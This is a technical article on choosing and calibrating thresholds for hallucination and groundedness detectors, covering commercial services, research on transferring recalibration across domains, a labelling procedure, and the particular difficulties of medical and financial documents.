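The correction is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift of ln(1/19), or −2.94. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and here 0.5 should become 0.05.

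All this assumes that the detector's scores keep the same distribution within each group of answers, grounded and ungrounded, which is often doubtful. A better generator makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be subtler and get lower scores. A new domain can also make the detector rank answers less accurately, as LettuceDetect's results outside RAGTruth showed. Moving the threshold or correcting for the base rate doesn't change the order of the answers, so neither can fix a poor ranking.

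### What the commercial services let an operator adjust

Microsoft documents no threshold option for Azure's detector. The operator chooses a domain (Medical or Generic) and a task (question answering or summarization). The Medical setting is for medical, healthcare and scientific content. There is no financial setting, and the documentation's example about an interest rate uses Generic.

According to Microsoft, the domain setting adjusts the detector's sensitivity to suit the field's terminology and patterns, and the task setting adjusts it to suit the task. Both also affect an optional feature that rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. The documentation gives no figures for either setting's effect and doesn't specify whether Medical flags more or less than Generic. An operator can check by running the same labelled answers through the service under Medical and Generic.

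Amazon Bedrock, the language-model service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, does have an adjustable threshold. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check gives each answer a grounding score, and the operator sets the minimum score for an answer to pass, from 0 to 0.99. A high score means the answer is grounded, the reverse of the convention used here. If the scores were calibrated, the shop's threshold of 0.2 would correspond to a Bedrock minimum of 0.8, but the documentation gives no calibration figures, so an operator shouldn't assume this.

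A second score and threshold cover relevance. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, the answer "The capital of UK is London" can be grounded in the source and still fail the relevance check. An operator tuning the grounding threshold should therefore count answers blocked for poor grounding separately from those blocked for irrelevance.

Bedrock's grounding check has had two tiers since October 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) dates the tiers for Bedrock's other filters to June 2025. The grounding check's Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier accepts answers that reason or converse about the source, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for both thresholds for such uses. This tier also gives more consistent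 scores to answers that say the same thing in different words.

The choice of tier partly determines what counts as grounded. The kettle's discounted price for members, for example, is an inference from the source, and the Classic tier may mark it down. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends considering Standard when strict checking blocks too many valid answers. It also gives having thresholds tuned for Classic but not yet tested on Standard as a reason to stay on Classic. The same answer can get different scores in the two tiers, so an old threshold could block many more answers or many fewer after a switch.

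This can happen by accident. AWS warns that if an operator updates a Standard guardrail through the API without specifying the tier, the service resets it to Classic. The threshold might still look correct, but it would apply to different scores.

Scores can also drift within a single conversation. The consultancy Caylent used Bedrock's check on a chatbot for a legal services firm before the Standard tier existed. Caylent's *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* reports that the check worked well on short, isolated questions, but that grounding scores fell as conversations went on and even well-grounded answers often scored low. With a fixed minimum score, the chatbot would block more good answers as a conversation got longer. Caylent published no figures, and the Standard tier may have reduced the problem, but an operator should still include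 late turns in the test data.

Google's service returns a support score from 0 to 1. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes the score as a loose approximation of the share of grounded claims, so it isn't a probability either. In one example, the answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* and then says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. One of its two claims is wrong, and the score is 0.54.

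One ungrounded claim in a long answer may have little effect on an average score like this one, or on Azure's score, which is the proportion of the text that is ungrounded. Google's service can also return a score for each claim, so an operator who wants the strict rule could apply a threshold to the lowest of those. The "citation threshold" setting, 0.6 by default, controls how strong the evidence must be before the service cites a passage for a claim. The page describes no domain setting.

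| Service | What its number measures | What the operator can set |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Share of the text that is ungrounded | Domain and task |
| Bedrock | Confidence that the answer is grounded | Minimum score, tier |
| Google | Roughly, the share of claims that are grounded | Citation threshold, scores for each claim |

General advice about strictness is hard to apply. For example, a tutorial on DZone, a site for software developers, suggests that a customer-facing finance application may need a high Bedrock threshold because it can tolerate fewer errors. This follows from the cost rule, but whether "high" means 0.8 or 0.95 depends on the costs and on how the scores behave on that application's documents.

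### Does recalibration carry over?

An operator moving into a new domain would like to reuse labels from the old one. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well this works. Their judges assessed whether answers were correct rather than whether they were grounded, but the statistical problem is the same.

Two small language models each answered 40 questions in each of eight domains, including arithmetic, programming, dialogue summaries and several kinds of factual question. The judges read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then scored the model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, with no explanation.

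Each transfer consists of a judge, an old domain and a new domain. There are 56 ordered pairs of domains, so the eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters give 448 transfers, the four with 7 to 9 billion give 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 56. Repeating the first 448 with answers from the second generator brings the total to 1,176 transfers across 13 judges.

For each transfer, they fitted corrections to the scores on 24 labelled answers from the old domain or 16 from the new one, then tested them on the other 24 answers from the new domain. They counted a correction as harmful if it gave a worse Brier score than leaving the scores alone. The table shows the main results for the eight smaller judges:

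| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Harmful | Harmful, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, old domain | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Platt scaling, old domain | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Temperature scaling, seven other domains pooled | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from new domain | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from new domain | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |
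| Base-rate correction without labels | +0.023 | 49% | 59% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize that temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain did harm in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for Platt scaling fitted elsewhere. This comparison changes both the labels and the method. When only the labels changed, harm fell from 34 to 12 percent for Platt scaling but only from 13 to 9 percent for temperature scaling, which could easily be chance. New labels probably help Platt scaling more because it learns a shift as well as a slope, so a fit from the old domain includes that domain's base rate.

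The fits from the old domain also had only 24 labels, so a fifth of the Platt fits had a slope of almost zero, which gives nearly every answer the same score. An operator with thousands of labels from the old domain would avoid that problem but would still have the base-rate problem.

The raw scores were also so bad that almost any correction would help. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while a judge that always answered 0.5 would get 0.25. Temperature scaling with the 16 new labels brought the average down to 0.243. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moving very overconfident scores towards 0.5, which takes few labels.

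Reusing Platt scaling from the old domain was riskier for better judges. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299. Platt scaling from the old domain made them slightly worse on average and hurt them in 55 percent of transfers, while Platt scaling with new labels improved them by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, got worse by 0.052 with old labels, and improved by 0.052 with new ones. One strong judge isn't enough to establish a trend, but a good groundedness detector is probably closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 than to the eight small judges.

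### Why unlabelled answers are not enough

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain using only unlabelled answers, even though these are plentiful. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. Suppose every answer in the new domain is identical and gets the same score. The unlabelled data are the same whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are ungrounded, so any method must return the same probability *q* that an answer is ungrounded in both cases. Its errors in the two cases are |*q* − 1/4| and |*q* − 3/4|. These add up to at least 1/2, so one of them must be at least 1/4.

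Two organizations can disagree about whether the same answer is grounded, because one may accept a reasonable inference from the source while the other rejects it. Only the answers an organization has labeled show which rule it applies.

The proof need not apply to a method that makes an assumption about the new domain. The method in the last row of the table assumes that only the base rate has changed, and estimates the new rate from unlabelled scores. It worked on artificial changes of this kind. On real changes of domain, it made the scores worse on average and did harm in about half the transfers. It used only 16 scores and started from the weak Platt fits, so it might do better with a larger sample. Still, the result suggests that applying the base-rate formula alone to a new domain is risky.

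Another approach gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. In these experiments, a simple classifier could usually separate the questions from two domains perfectly, so almost no old examples resembled the new ones. The results were nearly the same as with ordinary Platt scaling.

The size of the change in base rate wasn't a reliable warning sign either. Its correlation with the effect of transferred Platt scaling was 0.25 for the first generator and 0.09 for the second, and neither was clearly different from zero. The Brier score of the raw scores on the 16 new labels was a better predictor. Afrin and Shihab also devised a formal test for rejecting a transferred correction, but even with 1,024 labels from each domain it detected only 13 percent of the failures. They conclude that the labels are better used to fit a new correction.

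Comparing the average score with the share of ungrounded answers is still a useful quick check, because the average calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between them. If the scores average 0.30 and 5 percent of the answers are ungrounded, the error is at least 0.25. But a match doesn't show that the scores are calibrated. Suppose half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, but 75 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second are ungrounded. The average score and the ungrounded share are then both 0.5, yet every score is off by 0.5.

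### Better probabilities, worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also tested how recalibration affected decisions. They accepted an answer if the judge's confidence in it was at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to each answer withheld. Platt scaling fitted on the seven other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74 to 37 percent and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728.

The size of that increase is hard to interpret. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is 1, but with 63 percent of answers withheld, the average penalty could then be at most 0.685. The penalty for a wrong answer may have been higher, in which case 0.5 was not the best threshold to begin with.

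A correction borrowed from another domain can improve a detector's Brier score and still cause more mistakes, as an invented case shows. Suppose 40 of 100 answers in a new domain are ungrounded, and the detector gives every answer a 0.01 probability of being ungrounded. The borrowed correction raises every score to 0.55, which is much closer to the true rate of 0.40, and the Brier score improves from 0.39 to 0.26. But if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so the detector goes from flagging nothing to flagging everything and makes 60 mistakes instead of 40.

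A fully calibrated score of 0.40 would have left the decisions unchanged. With calibrated scores, the cost rule does at least as well as any other rule based on the same scores. A correction that only reduces the average error doesn't guarantee this, so an operator should measure the cost of the decisions as well as the quality of the probabilities.

### How far the transfer study applies to groundedness

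The study has several limitations besides its use of correctness labels. The generators had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so their errors may be cruder than those of a current chatbot. With 40 questions per domain, the result of each transfer is very noisy, although the main conclusions held across ten different splits of the data. The labels came from automatic rules, and in two domains a small language model decided the borderline cases.

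The judges also received at most the first 300 characters of each answer. A worked arithmetic solution usually ends with its result, so this limit may often have cut off the number that determined the label. This could explain some of the very poor raw scores.

The sample size of 16 is probably the result least likely to transfer. If 5 percent of answers are ungrounded, a random sample of 16 has a 44 percent chance of containing no ungrounded answers, and a method can't learn what errors look like from a sample without any. Temperature scaling is also a poor match for such a low base rate because it has no shift term.

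Inherited thresholds can also fail in groundedness detection. *HalluDetect* ran two detectors with inherited thresholds on a legal chatbot, and most of their flags were wrong.

### A tuning procedure

An operator can start by running the detector without acting on its verdicts. On Bedrock, for instance, customers can set the action to "none", so that the service reports its findings but blocks nothing. After a few weeks, the operator may have 10,000 stored answers with scores.

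The next step is to sort the answers into bands by score and have people label the same number from each band. In a purely random sample, most of the labeling would go to answers with low scores, and at a base rate of 5 percent, people would have to label about 1,200 answers to find 60 ungrounded ones. In this invented example, the shop labels 60 answers from each of five bands, 300 in total. For each band, it then compares the cost of letting the answers through, at $8 per ungrounded answer, with the cost of flagging them, at $2 per grounded answer.

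| Score | Answers | Ungrounded among 60 labelled | Estimated ungrounded in band | Cost of letting through | Cost of flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 2,000 | 3 | 100 | $800 | $3,800 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1,000 | 6 | 100 | $800 | $1,800 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 600 | 9 | 90 | $720 | $1,020 |
| 0.8–1 | 400 | 30 | 200 | $1,600 | $400 |

Flagging is cheaper than not flagging only in the top band, so the threshold on this detector's raw scores should be 0.8. The total cost is then $2,720, compared with $3,920 without a detector. Applying the cost rule's threshold of 0.2 to the raw scores would have raised the shop's total to $7,020.

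At a threshold of 0.8, the detector catches only 200 of the estimated 490 ungrounded answers. If that seems unacceptable, the shop has probably set the cost of a miss too low. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cost rule gives a cutoff of 1/11, about 9 percent. The ungrounded rate in every band above 0.4 exceeds this cutoff, and flagging those bands would catch 390 of the 490. The shop can redo this calculation for any costs without labelling another answer.

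The shop can also use the labels to fit Platt scaling if it wants probabilities. The fit must weight each label by the number of answers it represents, which is 100 in the lowest band and about 7 in the highest. Otherwise the probabilities will reflect the labelled sample's base rate of 16 percent instead of the true 5 percent.

Sixty labels per band are enough for most of the decisions. In the band from 0.6 to 0.8, 15 percent of the labelled answers were ungrounded, but the true share could plausibly be from about 6 to 24 percent, so leaving these answers unflagged might be the wrong choice. Even at 24 percent, though, flagging would save only about $240 on the 600 answers. Extra labels are more valuable in the lowest band. None of the 60 labelled answers there were ungrounded, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, which would mean 300 undetected ungrounded answers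 among the 6,000.

The shop should then check the threshold on new answers, because it used the old labels to choose it. Labeling about 100 flagged answers would give the precision to within 10 percentage points. Labeling another 300 unflagged answers would give the residual error, here about 3 percent, to within 2 points. With the old labels, the total comes to about 700. These numbers come from ordinary sampling arithmetic, and a service with more errors would need fewer labels.

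Labelling mistakes matter most where errors are rare. If annotators wrongly marked 2 percent of the grounded answers in the lowest band as ungrounded, the shop would count 120 errors that don't exist. A second person should therefore check every answer in the low bands that the first marked as ungrounded. In the experiment with science articles, reviewers who saw the relevant paragraphs needed about 33 seconds per correct judgment. At that rate, 700 labels would take six to seven hours, though checking a whole answer usually takes longer than checking one detail.

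A new version of the detector or a change of tier requires a new threshold. After a change of generator, the shop can start with the 400 labels for the check and repeat the full procedure only if precision or residual error has changed. A new domain needs its own labels from the start. Until the shop has them, temperature scaling pooled over several earlier domains is a reasonable stopgap, as long as a person reviews the flags.

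## What changes when the documents are medical?

Medical text is hard for groundedness detectors because the size of a difference in wording can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "Zestril" and "lisinopril" look unrelated but name the same drug. The source is also usually a patient's record, written by many people over days or years, and later entries can override earlier ones.

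### Errors that look like the source

These invented examples show the kinds of error that matter most in a clinical note or summary:

| Error | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Patient denies chest pain | Patient reports chest pain |
| Dose or unit | Levothyroxine 50 micrograms daily | Levothyroxine 50 milligrams daily |
| Timing | Stopped warfarin in March | Takes warfarin |
| Wrong person | Father had stomach ulcers | History of stomach ulcers |
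| Certainty | Possible pneumonia, scan pending | Pneumonia |
| Wrong side | Blocked artery on the left | Blocked artery on the right |
| Abbreviation | MS, meaning mitral stenosis (a heart valve problem) | Multiple sclerosis |

Most of these answers reuse the source's vocabulary, so a detector that relies on matching words will tend to accept them. For example, the unit error multiplies the dose by a thousand but changes only a few letters.

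Some of these errors are common in practice. In summaries of stroke procedures, *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports that 44.7 percent of hallucinations concerned the side of the affected blood vessel. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, 19 of a model's 42 hallucinations were wrong dosing advice. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a model that sometimes invented an average body temperature when it reformatted nurses' records. The developers considered the remaining risk unacceptable even with nurses checking every note, and stopped using the model for vital signs.

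Timing is a particular problem for detectors that split the source into chunks, because they usually score a claim by the chunk that supports it best. If a note from January lists warfarin and a note from March records that the doctor stopped it, the January note fully supports "the patient takes warfarin", so the detector accepts the claim. A rule that lets one contradicting chunk outweigh any support would reject the true claim that the patient no longer takes warfarin, because the January note contradicts it. A detector needs both notes together, with their dates, to judge both claims correctly.

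Written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model's output will reflect a changed detail. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding, or reversing the severity. In 72.9 percent of cases, averaged over 11 open-weight models, neither the written reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit. For example, when "acute" mountain sickness was changed to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

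Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5 percent of them, so keeping the same answer was usually acceptable. However, the models' reasoning ignored the new detail, which is worrying. These were fairly small models answering exam questions, and a judge told to compare two texts would probably do better.

### Conclusions that the record does not state

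A clinician's note is supposed to interpret what the patient said, so a detector that accepts only explicit statements will flag many good notes. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the medical software company Augnito, tested this on AI-written notes for 100 consultations. A judge told to flag anything not directly stated gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2 percent. A second judge accepted synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences, looked up terms in medical databases, and worked through five written steps for each claim. Its rate was 9.1 percent, close to the human annotators' 10.4 percent.

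In the paper's main example, a man with burning stomach pain takes ibuprofen every day and Zestril for his blood pressure. The literal judge flagged "lisinopril" (the generic name for Zestril), "postprandial" (after meals) and a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never named. The second judge accepted all three.

The first two are clearly grounded, but the diagnosis is debatable. The doctor stopped the ibuprofen, started a drug to protect the stomach lining, and ordered tests, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. These steps suggest that the doctor suspected an ulcer, but the note lists "peptic ulcer disease" without "suspected", so the next doctor could easily take it as confirmed. The second judge also accepted a plan that the doctor never mentioned, to consider referring the man to a specialist if his symptoms persisted. The note also lists a "15 pack-year"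 smoking history. A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, but the man said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the amount is made up.

The similar averages don't show that the second judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. The paper reports that both judges caught two fabrications, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the published note, so they were apparently added as illustrations. The study gives good evidence that literal checking flags too much, but weaker evidence that the lenient judge still catches the dangerous errors.

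As a middle course, a hospital could accept synonyms, accept an inferred diagnosis only if the note marks it as suspected, and reject any inferred number. Azure's Medical setting may make some of these allowances, but Microsoft doesn't document which.

### Omissions

A groundedness detector checks only the claims an answer makes, so it misses omissions. If a discharge summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence in it can still be grounded, but the next doctor may prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

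Omissions may be more common than hallucinations. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes from 18 experimental set-ups. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they found a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent, and 44 percent of the hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care. The two rates may not be directly comparable, because omissions have to be counted against the source instead of the note. The researchers are affiliated with a company, Tortus AI.

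A summary is supposed to leave out most of the record. In Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues' *VeriFact* (2025), a typical patient's record had 25 notes of about 375 words each, or roughly 9,000 words, and the typical AI-written summary of the hospital stay had 164 words. If the check were reversed to find omissions, by extracting facts from the record and looking for each one in the summary, it would report hundreds of missing facts, nearly all of them rightly left out.

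Someone therefore has to decide which facts are essential. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts an omission only if the missing information is clinically important and necessary for safe and effective care, which takes clinical judgment. A hospital could avoid some of this difficulty by running the reversed check only on a fixed list of items, such as allergies, medication changes, pending test results and follow-up appointments.

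Some evidence suggests that judges can spot missing content. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study of 270 medical questions in which one model agreed with human annotators 89 percent of the time about whether an answer lacked something. But agreement can be high simply because few answers lack anything, and the paper leaves open whether judges can match skilled clinicians at this task.

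### Clinicians as the ceiling

*VeriFact* provides the best evidence on real patient records. The system splits a summary into claims and retrieves facts from the patient's record for each one. It then uses Llama 3.1 70B to judge whether the facts support the claim, don't support it, or don't address it. Chung and colleagues tested it on 13,290 statements from AI-written and human-written summaries for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

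| AI-written summaries | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The researchers conclude that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with one colleague. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, while only one of the three clinicians disagrees with the majority. An average clinician therefore disagrees with the majority about half as often as with a colleague, and so agrees with it on roughly 94 percent of claims and 92 percent of sentences. These figures slightly favor the clinicians, since their own votes help form the majority. Still, VeriFact seems about level with them on sentences and somewhat behind on claims.

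High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every claim is supported. Going by the published statistics, clinicians labelled more than 90 percent of the AI-written claims "supported", so a detector that accepted everything would have scored about as well as VeriFact on those claims.

The clinicians agreed much less about errors. Among AI-written claims that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was 34.0 percent. This figure is low partly because only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees in any two-to-one split, but it also means that hardly any of these verdicts were unanimous. According to the published counts for all the statements, all three clinicians chose "not supported" in fewer than a tenth of the cases where any of them did.

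Disagreement among experts limits how well anyone can measure a detector's sensitivity on clinical text. When a detector misses a claim that one expert labeled ungrounded, the detector may be wrong, or its output may match another expert's judgment. Measurement is similarly limited for harder judgments, such as those about diagnosis and safety. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other on these at a macro F1 of only 0.569 to 0.730, and that models agreed with physicians about as well.

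VeriFact's accuracy depended heavily on how much of the record it retrieved. Its agreement on AI-written claims was 70.9 percent with five facts per claim and 88.8 percent with 50, in an otherwise identical set-up. The order of the facts could matter too. One claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. When seven facts were sorted by relevance, the judge rejected the claim because other notes listed an infection as the cause. When the same facts were sorted by time, it accepted the claim because a nurse had recorded that he took the Ambien. The second verdict is wrong, since the nurse's note doesn't say that the Ambien caused the confusion, but the explanation for it reads just as well as the explanation for the first.

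The system also treats everything in the record as true, which follows from the definition of groundedness. But a record can contain an old misdiagnosis that a doctor has since corrected, and the system would pass a summary that repeats the misdiagnosis.

### Reasoning on medical questions

The best comparison of one model with and without reasoning comes from two medical parts of HaluBench, with questions about research papers (PubMedQA) and COVID-19 (CovidQA). Liu and colleagues used 1,000 cases of each and report macro F1:

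| Model | CovidQA, no reasoning → reasoning | PubMedQA, no reasoning → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.3 → 87.6 | 68.8 → 77.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.9 → 93.0 | 83.4 → 87.1 |
| HDM-4B-RL | 84.2 → 92.5 | 80.7 → 77.8 |

Reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons, by 4 to 9 points, and took about 1.8 times as long. The exception was HDM-4B-RL on PubMedQA, where reasoning lowered the score by 3 points, a difference small enough that chance could explain much of it. Among OpenAI's models, the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 also scored slightly higher than the reasoning model o4-mini on PubMedQA (88.2 against 86.0), but lower on CovidQA (90.8 against 94.2).

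These questions have short, tidy sources, so the results may not apply to patient records with conflicting notes. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison on patient records. In the scoping review, medical judges used step-by-step reasoning in only four of 49 studies.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another well-known test, is less relevant than its name suggests. It has 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, each with a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The best model had an F1 of only 0.625 on the hard cases, but a case counted as hard only if its hallucinated answer had fooled three language models. In 76 percent of the cases, the hallucinated answer misinterprets the question, and only 0.5 percent involve invented evidence. Half of the published comparison gives the detector no source, so that half tests medical knowledge rather than groundedness. The benchmark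 is still used, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), a larger collection of medical tests.

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on texts closer to clinical work. Twelve physicians rated the risk of 840 AI-written texts, including radiology summaries, visit notes and Spanish translations. The researchers prompted for errors of varying severity and counted omissions and overstated certainty as errors, as well as fabrications. All the judges reasoned before answering. GPT-4o caught 83.5 percent of the unsafe texts and passed 86.1 percent of the safe ones. After training on synthetic examples, it caught 79.2 percent and passed 90.6 percent.

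About a sixth of the texts answered medication questions without a source, so the results don't measure groundedness alone. The published figures also imply that about 55 percent of the texts were unsafe, far more than a hospital should expect.

A detector can also score well overall but be poor at catching one kind of error. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking each criterion separately. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, even the strictest judge approved nearly half of the answers that clinicians agreed were failures. A hospital should therefore test a detector separately on each kind of error in the first table, such as errors in negations, doses and dates. It can do this by inserting the errors into correct notes.

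### A threshold for discharge summaries

If a hospital considers a missed error in a discharge summary 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag anything with a calibrated probability of error above 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05 to minimize expected harm.

It should apply this threshold to sentences, because nearly all whole summaries would exceed it. The AI-written summaries in *VeriFact* typically had eight sentences. If 1.47 percent of sentences are ungrounded, as Asgari and colleagues found, and errors are independent, about 11 percent of such summaries contain at least one error, so the average summary exceeds the threshold even before the detector is run.

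At that rate, 14.7 of every 1,000 sentences would be ungrounded. The table applies the sensitivities and specificities that Aali and colleagues measured on whole texts, so it only illustrates what might happen with sentences. It gives the total penalty for errors in units of one false alarm.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Total cost |
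|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | – | 279 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 86.1% | 12.3 | 137 | 8% | 183 |
| GPT-4o after training | 79.2% | 90.6% | 11.6 | 93 | 11% | 151 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 91.9% | 56.0% | 13.5 | 434 | 3% | 456 |

The strictest detector catches the most errors but does more harm overall than having no detector, even though a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, more than 5 percent of flags must be correct for flagging to do more good than harm, and only 3 percent of this detector's flags are.

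The drawbacks of a strict detector are probably greater than the table shows, because the table assumes that clinicians read every flag. After too many false warnings, people tend to dismiss new ones unread, which is known as alert fatigue. The Llama detector flags almost every second sentence. If clinicians read only half of its flags, they would catch about 7 errors, compared with nearly 12 if they read all of the trained GPT-4o's flags. Hospitals don't have good evidence on how many false groundedness alarms clinicians will tolerate, so they should record how often clinicians open the flags and raise the threshold if the share they open falls.

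Removing flagged sentences automatically would avoid the fatigue but cause omissions. With the untrained GPT-4o, the software would delete 137 grounded sentences in every 1,000, possibly including the one that mentions the penicillin allergy.

The 19-to-1 ratio may also be too high for many sentences. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* studied 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Suppose that missing a hallucination is 19 times as bad as a false alarm for the 44 percent of hallucinations that could affect care, and that missing the rest does no harm. The average miss is then 8.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold rises to about 0.11. A hospital could keep the 0.05 threshold for sentences about drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses, and use a higher one for other sentences.

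The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on the error rate. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports hallucination rates of 1.47 to 61.6 percent in studies of medical summaries, and the rate used here is the lowest of these. At the 10.4 percent that Augnito's annotators found, 41 percent of the untrained GPT-4o's flags would be right instead of 8 percent.

Even a threshold tuned on local labels can let through more errors than intended. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, studied models that answer questions about medical images. They measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were grounded, but the same statistics apply. They wanted at most 20 percent of the accepted answers to be wrong. When they chose the most permissive threshold that met this limit on the labelled examples, the error rate on new examples exceeded the limit in 14 of 36 cases.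 This can easily happen when a threshold only just meets the limit on the sample used to choose it.

They then required a statistical upper bound on the error rate to stay below 20 percent, and the thresholds failed in only 1 of 20 cases. But this method often accepts few answers or none. With the results from all five models combined, it could not certify any threshold for an error limit of 5 percent.

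A hospital would probably want a much lower limit on the share of unflagged sentences that are ungrounded. To be 95 percent confident that this share is below 0.5 percent, clinicians would have to check at least 598 unflagged sentences and find none ungrounded. That would take one person about 24 hours at the speed of the clinicians in *VeriFact*. If one sentence turned out to be ungrounded, they would have to check about 950 in total.

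## What changes when the documents are financial?

An answer about a company's accounts often contains figures that do not appear in the source. For example, the user may ask how fast revenue grew when the source gives only the revenue for two years, so the model has to calculate the growth rate. A figure can also appear in the source but be wrong in the answer because it belongs to another year, unit, currency or company.

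Suppose the maker of the blue kettle publishes this table:

| $ millions | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 414 | 360 |
| Operating income | 38 | 45 |

A chatbot answers from a financial table that revenue grew 15 percent in 2025 and that operating income that year was $45 million. The growth rate is correct, since revenue rose from 360 to 414 and (414 − 360) / 360 = 0.15. But a detector that relies on matching words will tend to flag it because "15 percent" isn't in the table. The second claim is wrong because the 45 comes from the 2024 column, but the same detector will tend to pass it because "operating income", "2025" and "45" all appear in the table.

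Agand (2026) argues in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* that real financial systems mostly make mechanical errors. They read the adjacent column, confuse millions with billions, or run a correct calculation on the wrong inputs. Test sets in which a language model invents false statements contain few such errors.

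Splitting a filing into chunks makes these errors more likely, because the words "in millions" may end up in a different chunk from the figures they apply to. Agand's system therefore copies the last 300 characters of each chunk to the start of the next. It also labels each extracted fact as an actual figure, a limit or a formula. Without these labels, software can mistake a loan agreement's cap on leverage for the company's actual leverage, or read "SOFR plus 2.25%" (SOFR is a benchmark lending rate) as a fixed rate of 2.25%.

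### Checking each type of claim differently

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a system that splits an answer into claims, sorts them into six types, and checks each type in its own way. The last column gives the detector's F1 in percent:

| Type | Example | How the system checks it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Total revenue was $42.3 billion | Matches value, unit, period and company with a table cell | 88.1 |
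| Temporal | Revenue declined in the third quarter | Extracts the period and compares it | 92.3 |
| Entity | The finance chief is Jane Smith | Matches the name with the role | 95.6 |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15 percent from last year | Recalculates the change | 89.7 |
| Regulatory | SEC Rule 10b-5 requires this | Looks up the rule in a database | 91.8 |
| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4 percent | Reconstructs the formula and recalculates | 90.2 |

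For a computational claim, the system picks the implied formula from 47 templates, finds the inputs in the tables, and recalculates the result. It accepts the claim if the claimed and recalculated figures differ by no more than 0.5 percent. The regulatory check doesn't fit the strict definition of groundedness because it uses a database as well as the source.

The detector is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 examples that GPT-4o labelled. On a test set of 1,200 financial answers, its F1 was 91.4 percent, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4o and 76.3 for an early version of HHEM. It takes up to about 0.34 seconds per claim, compared with 6.1 seconds for GPT-4o, and the whole system costs $0.003 per question instead of $0.047. F1 fell to about 88 percent on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose output was not in the training data.

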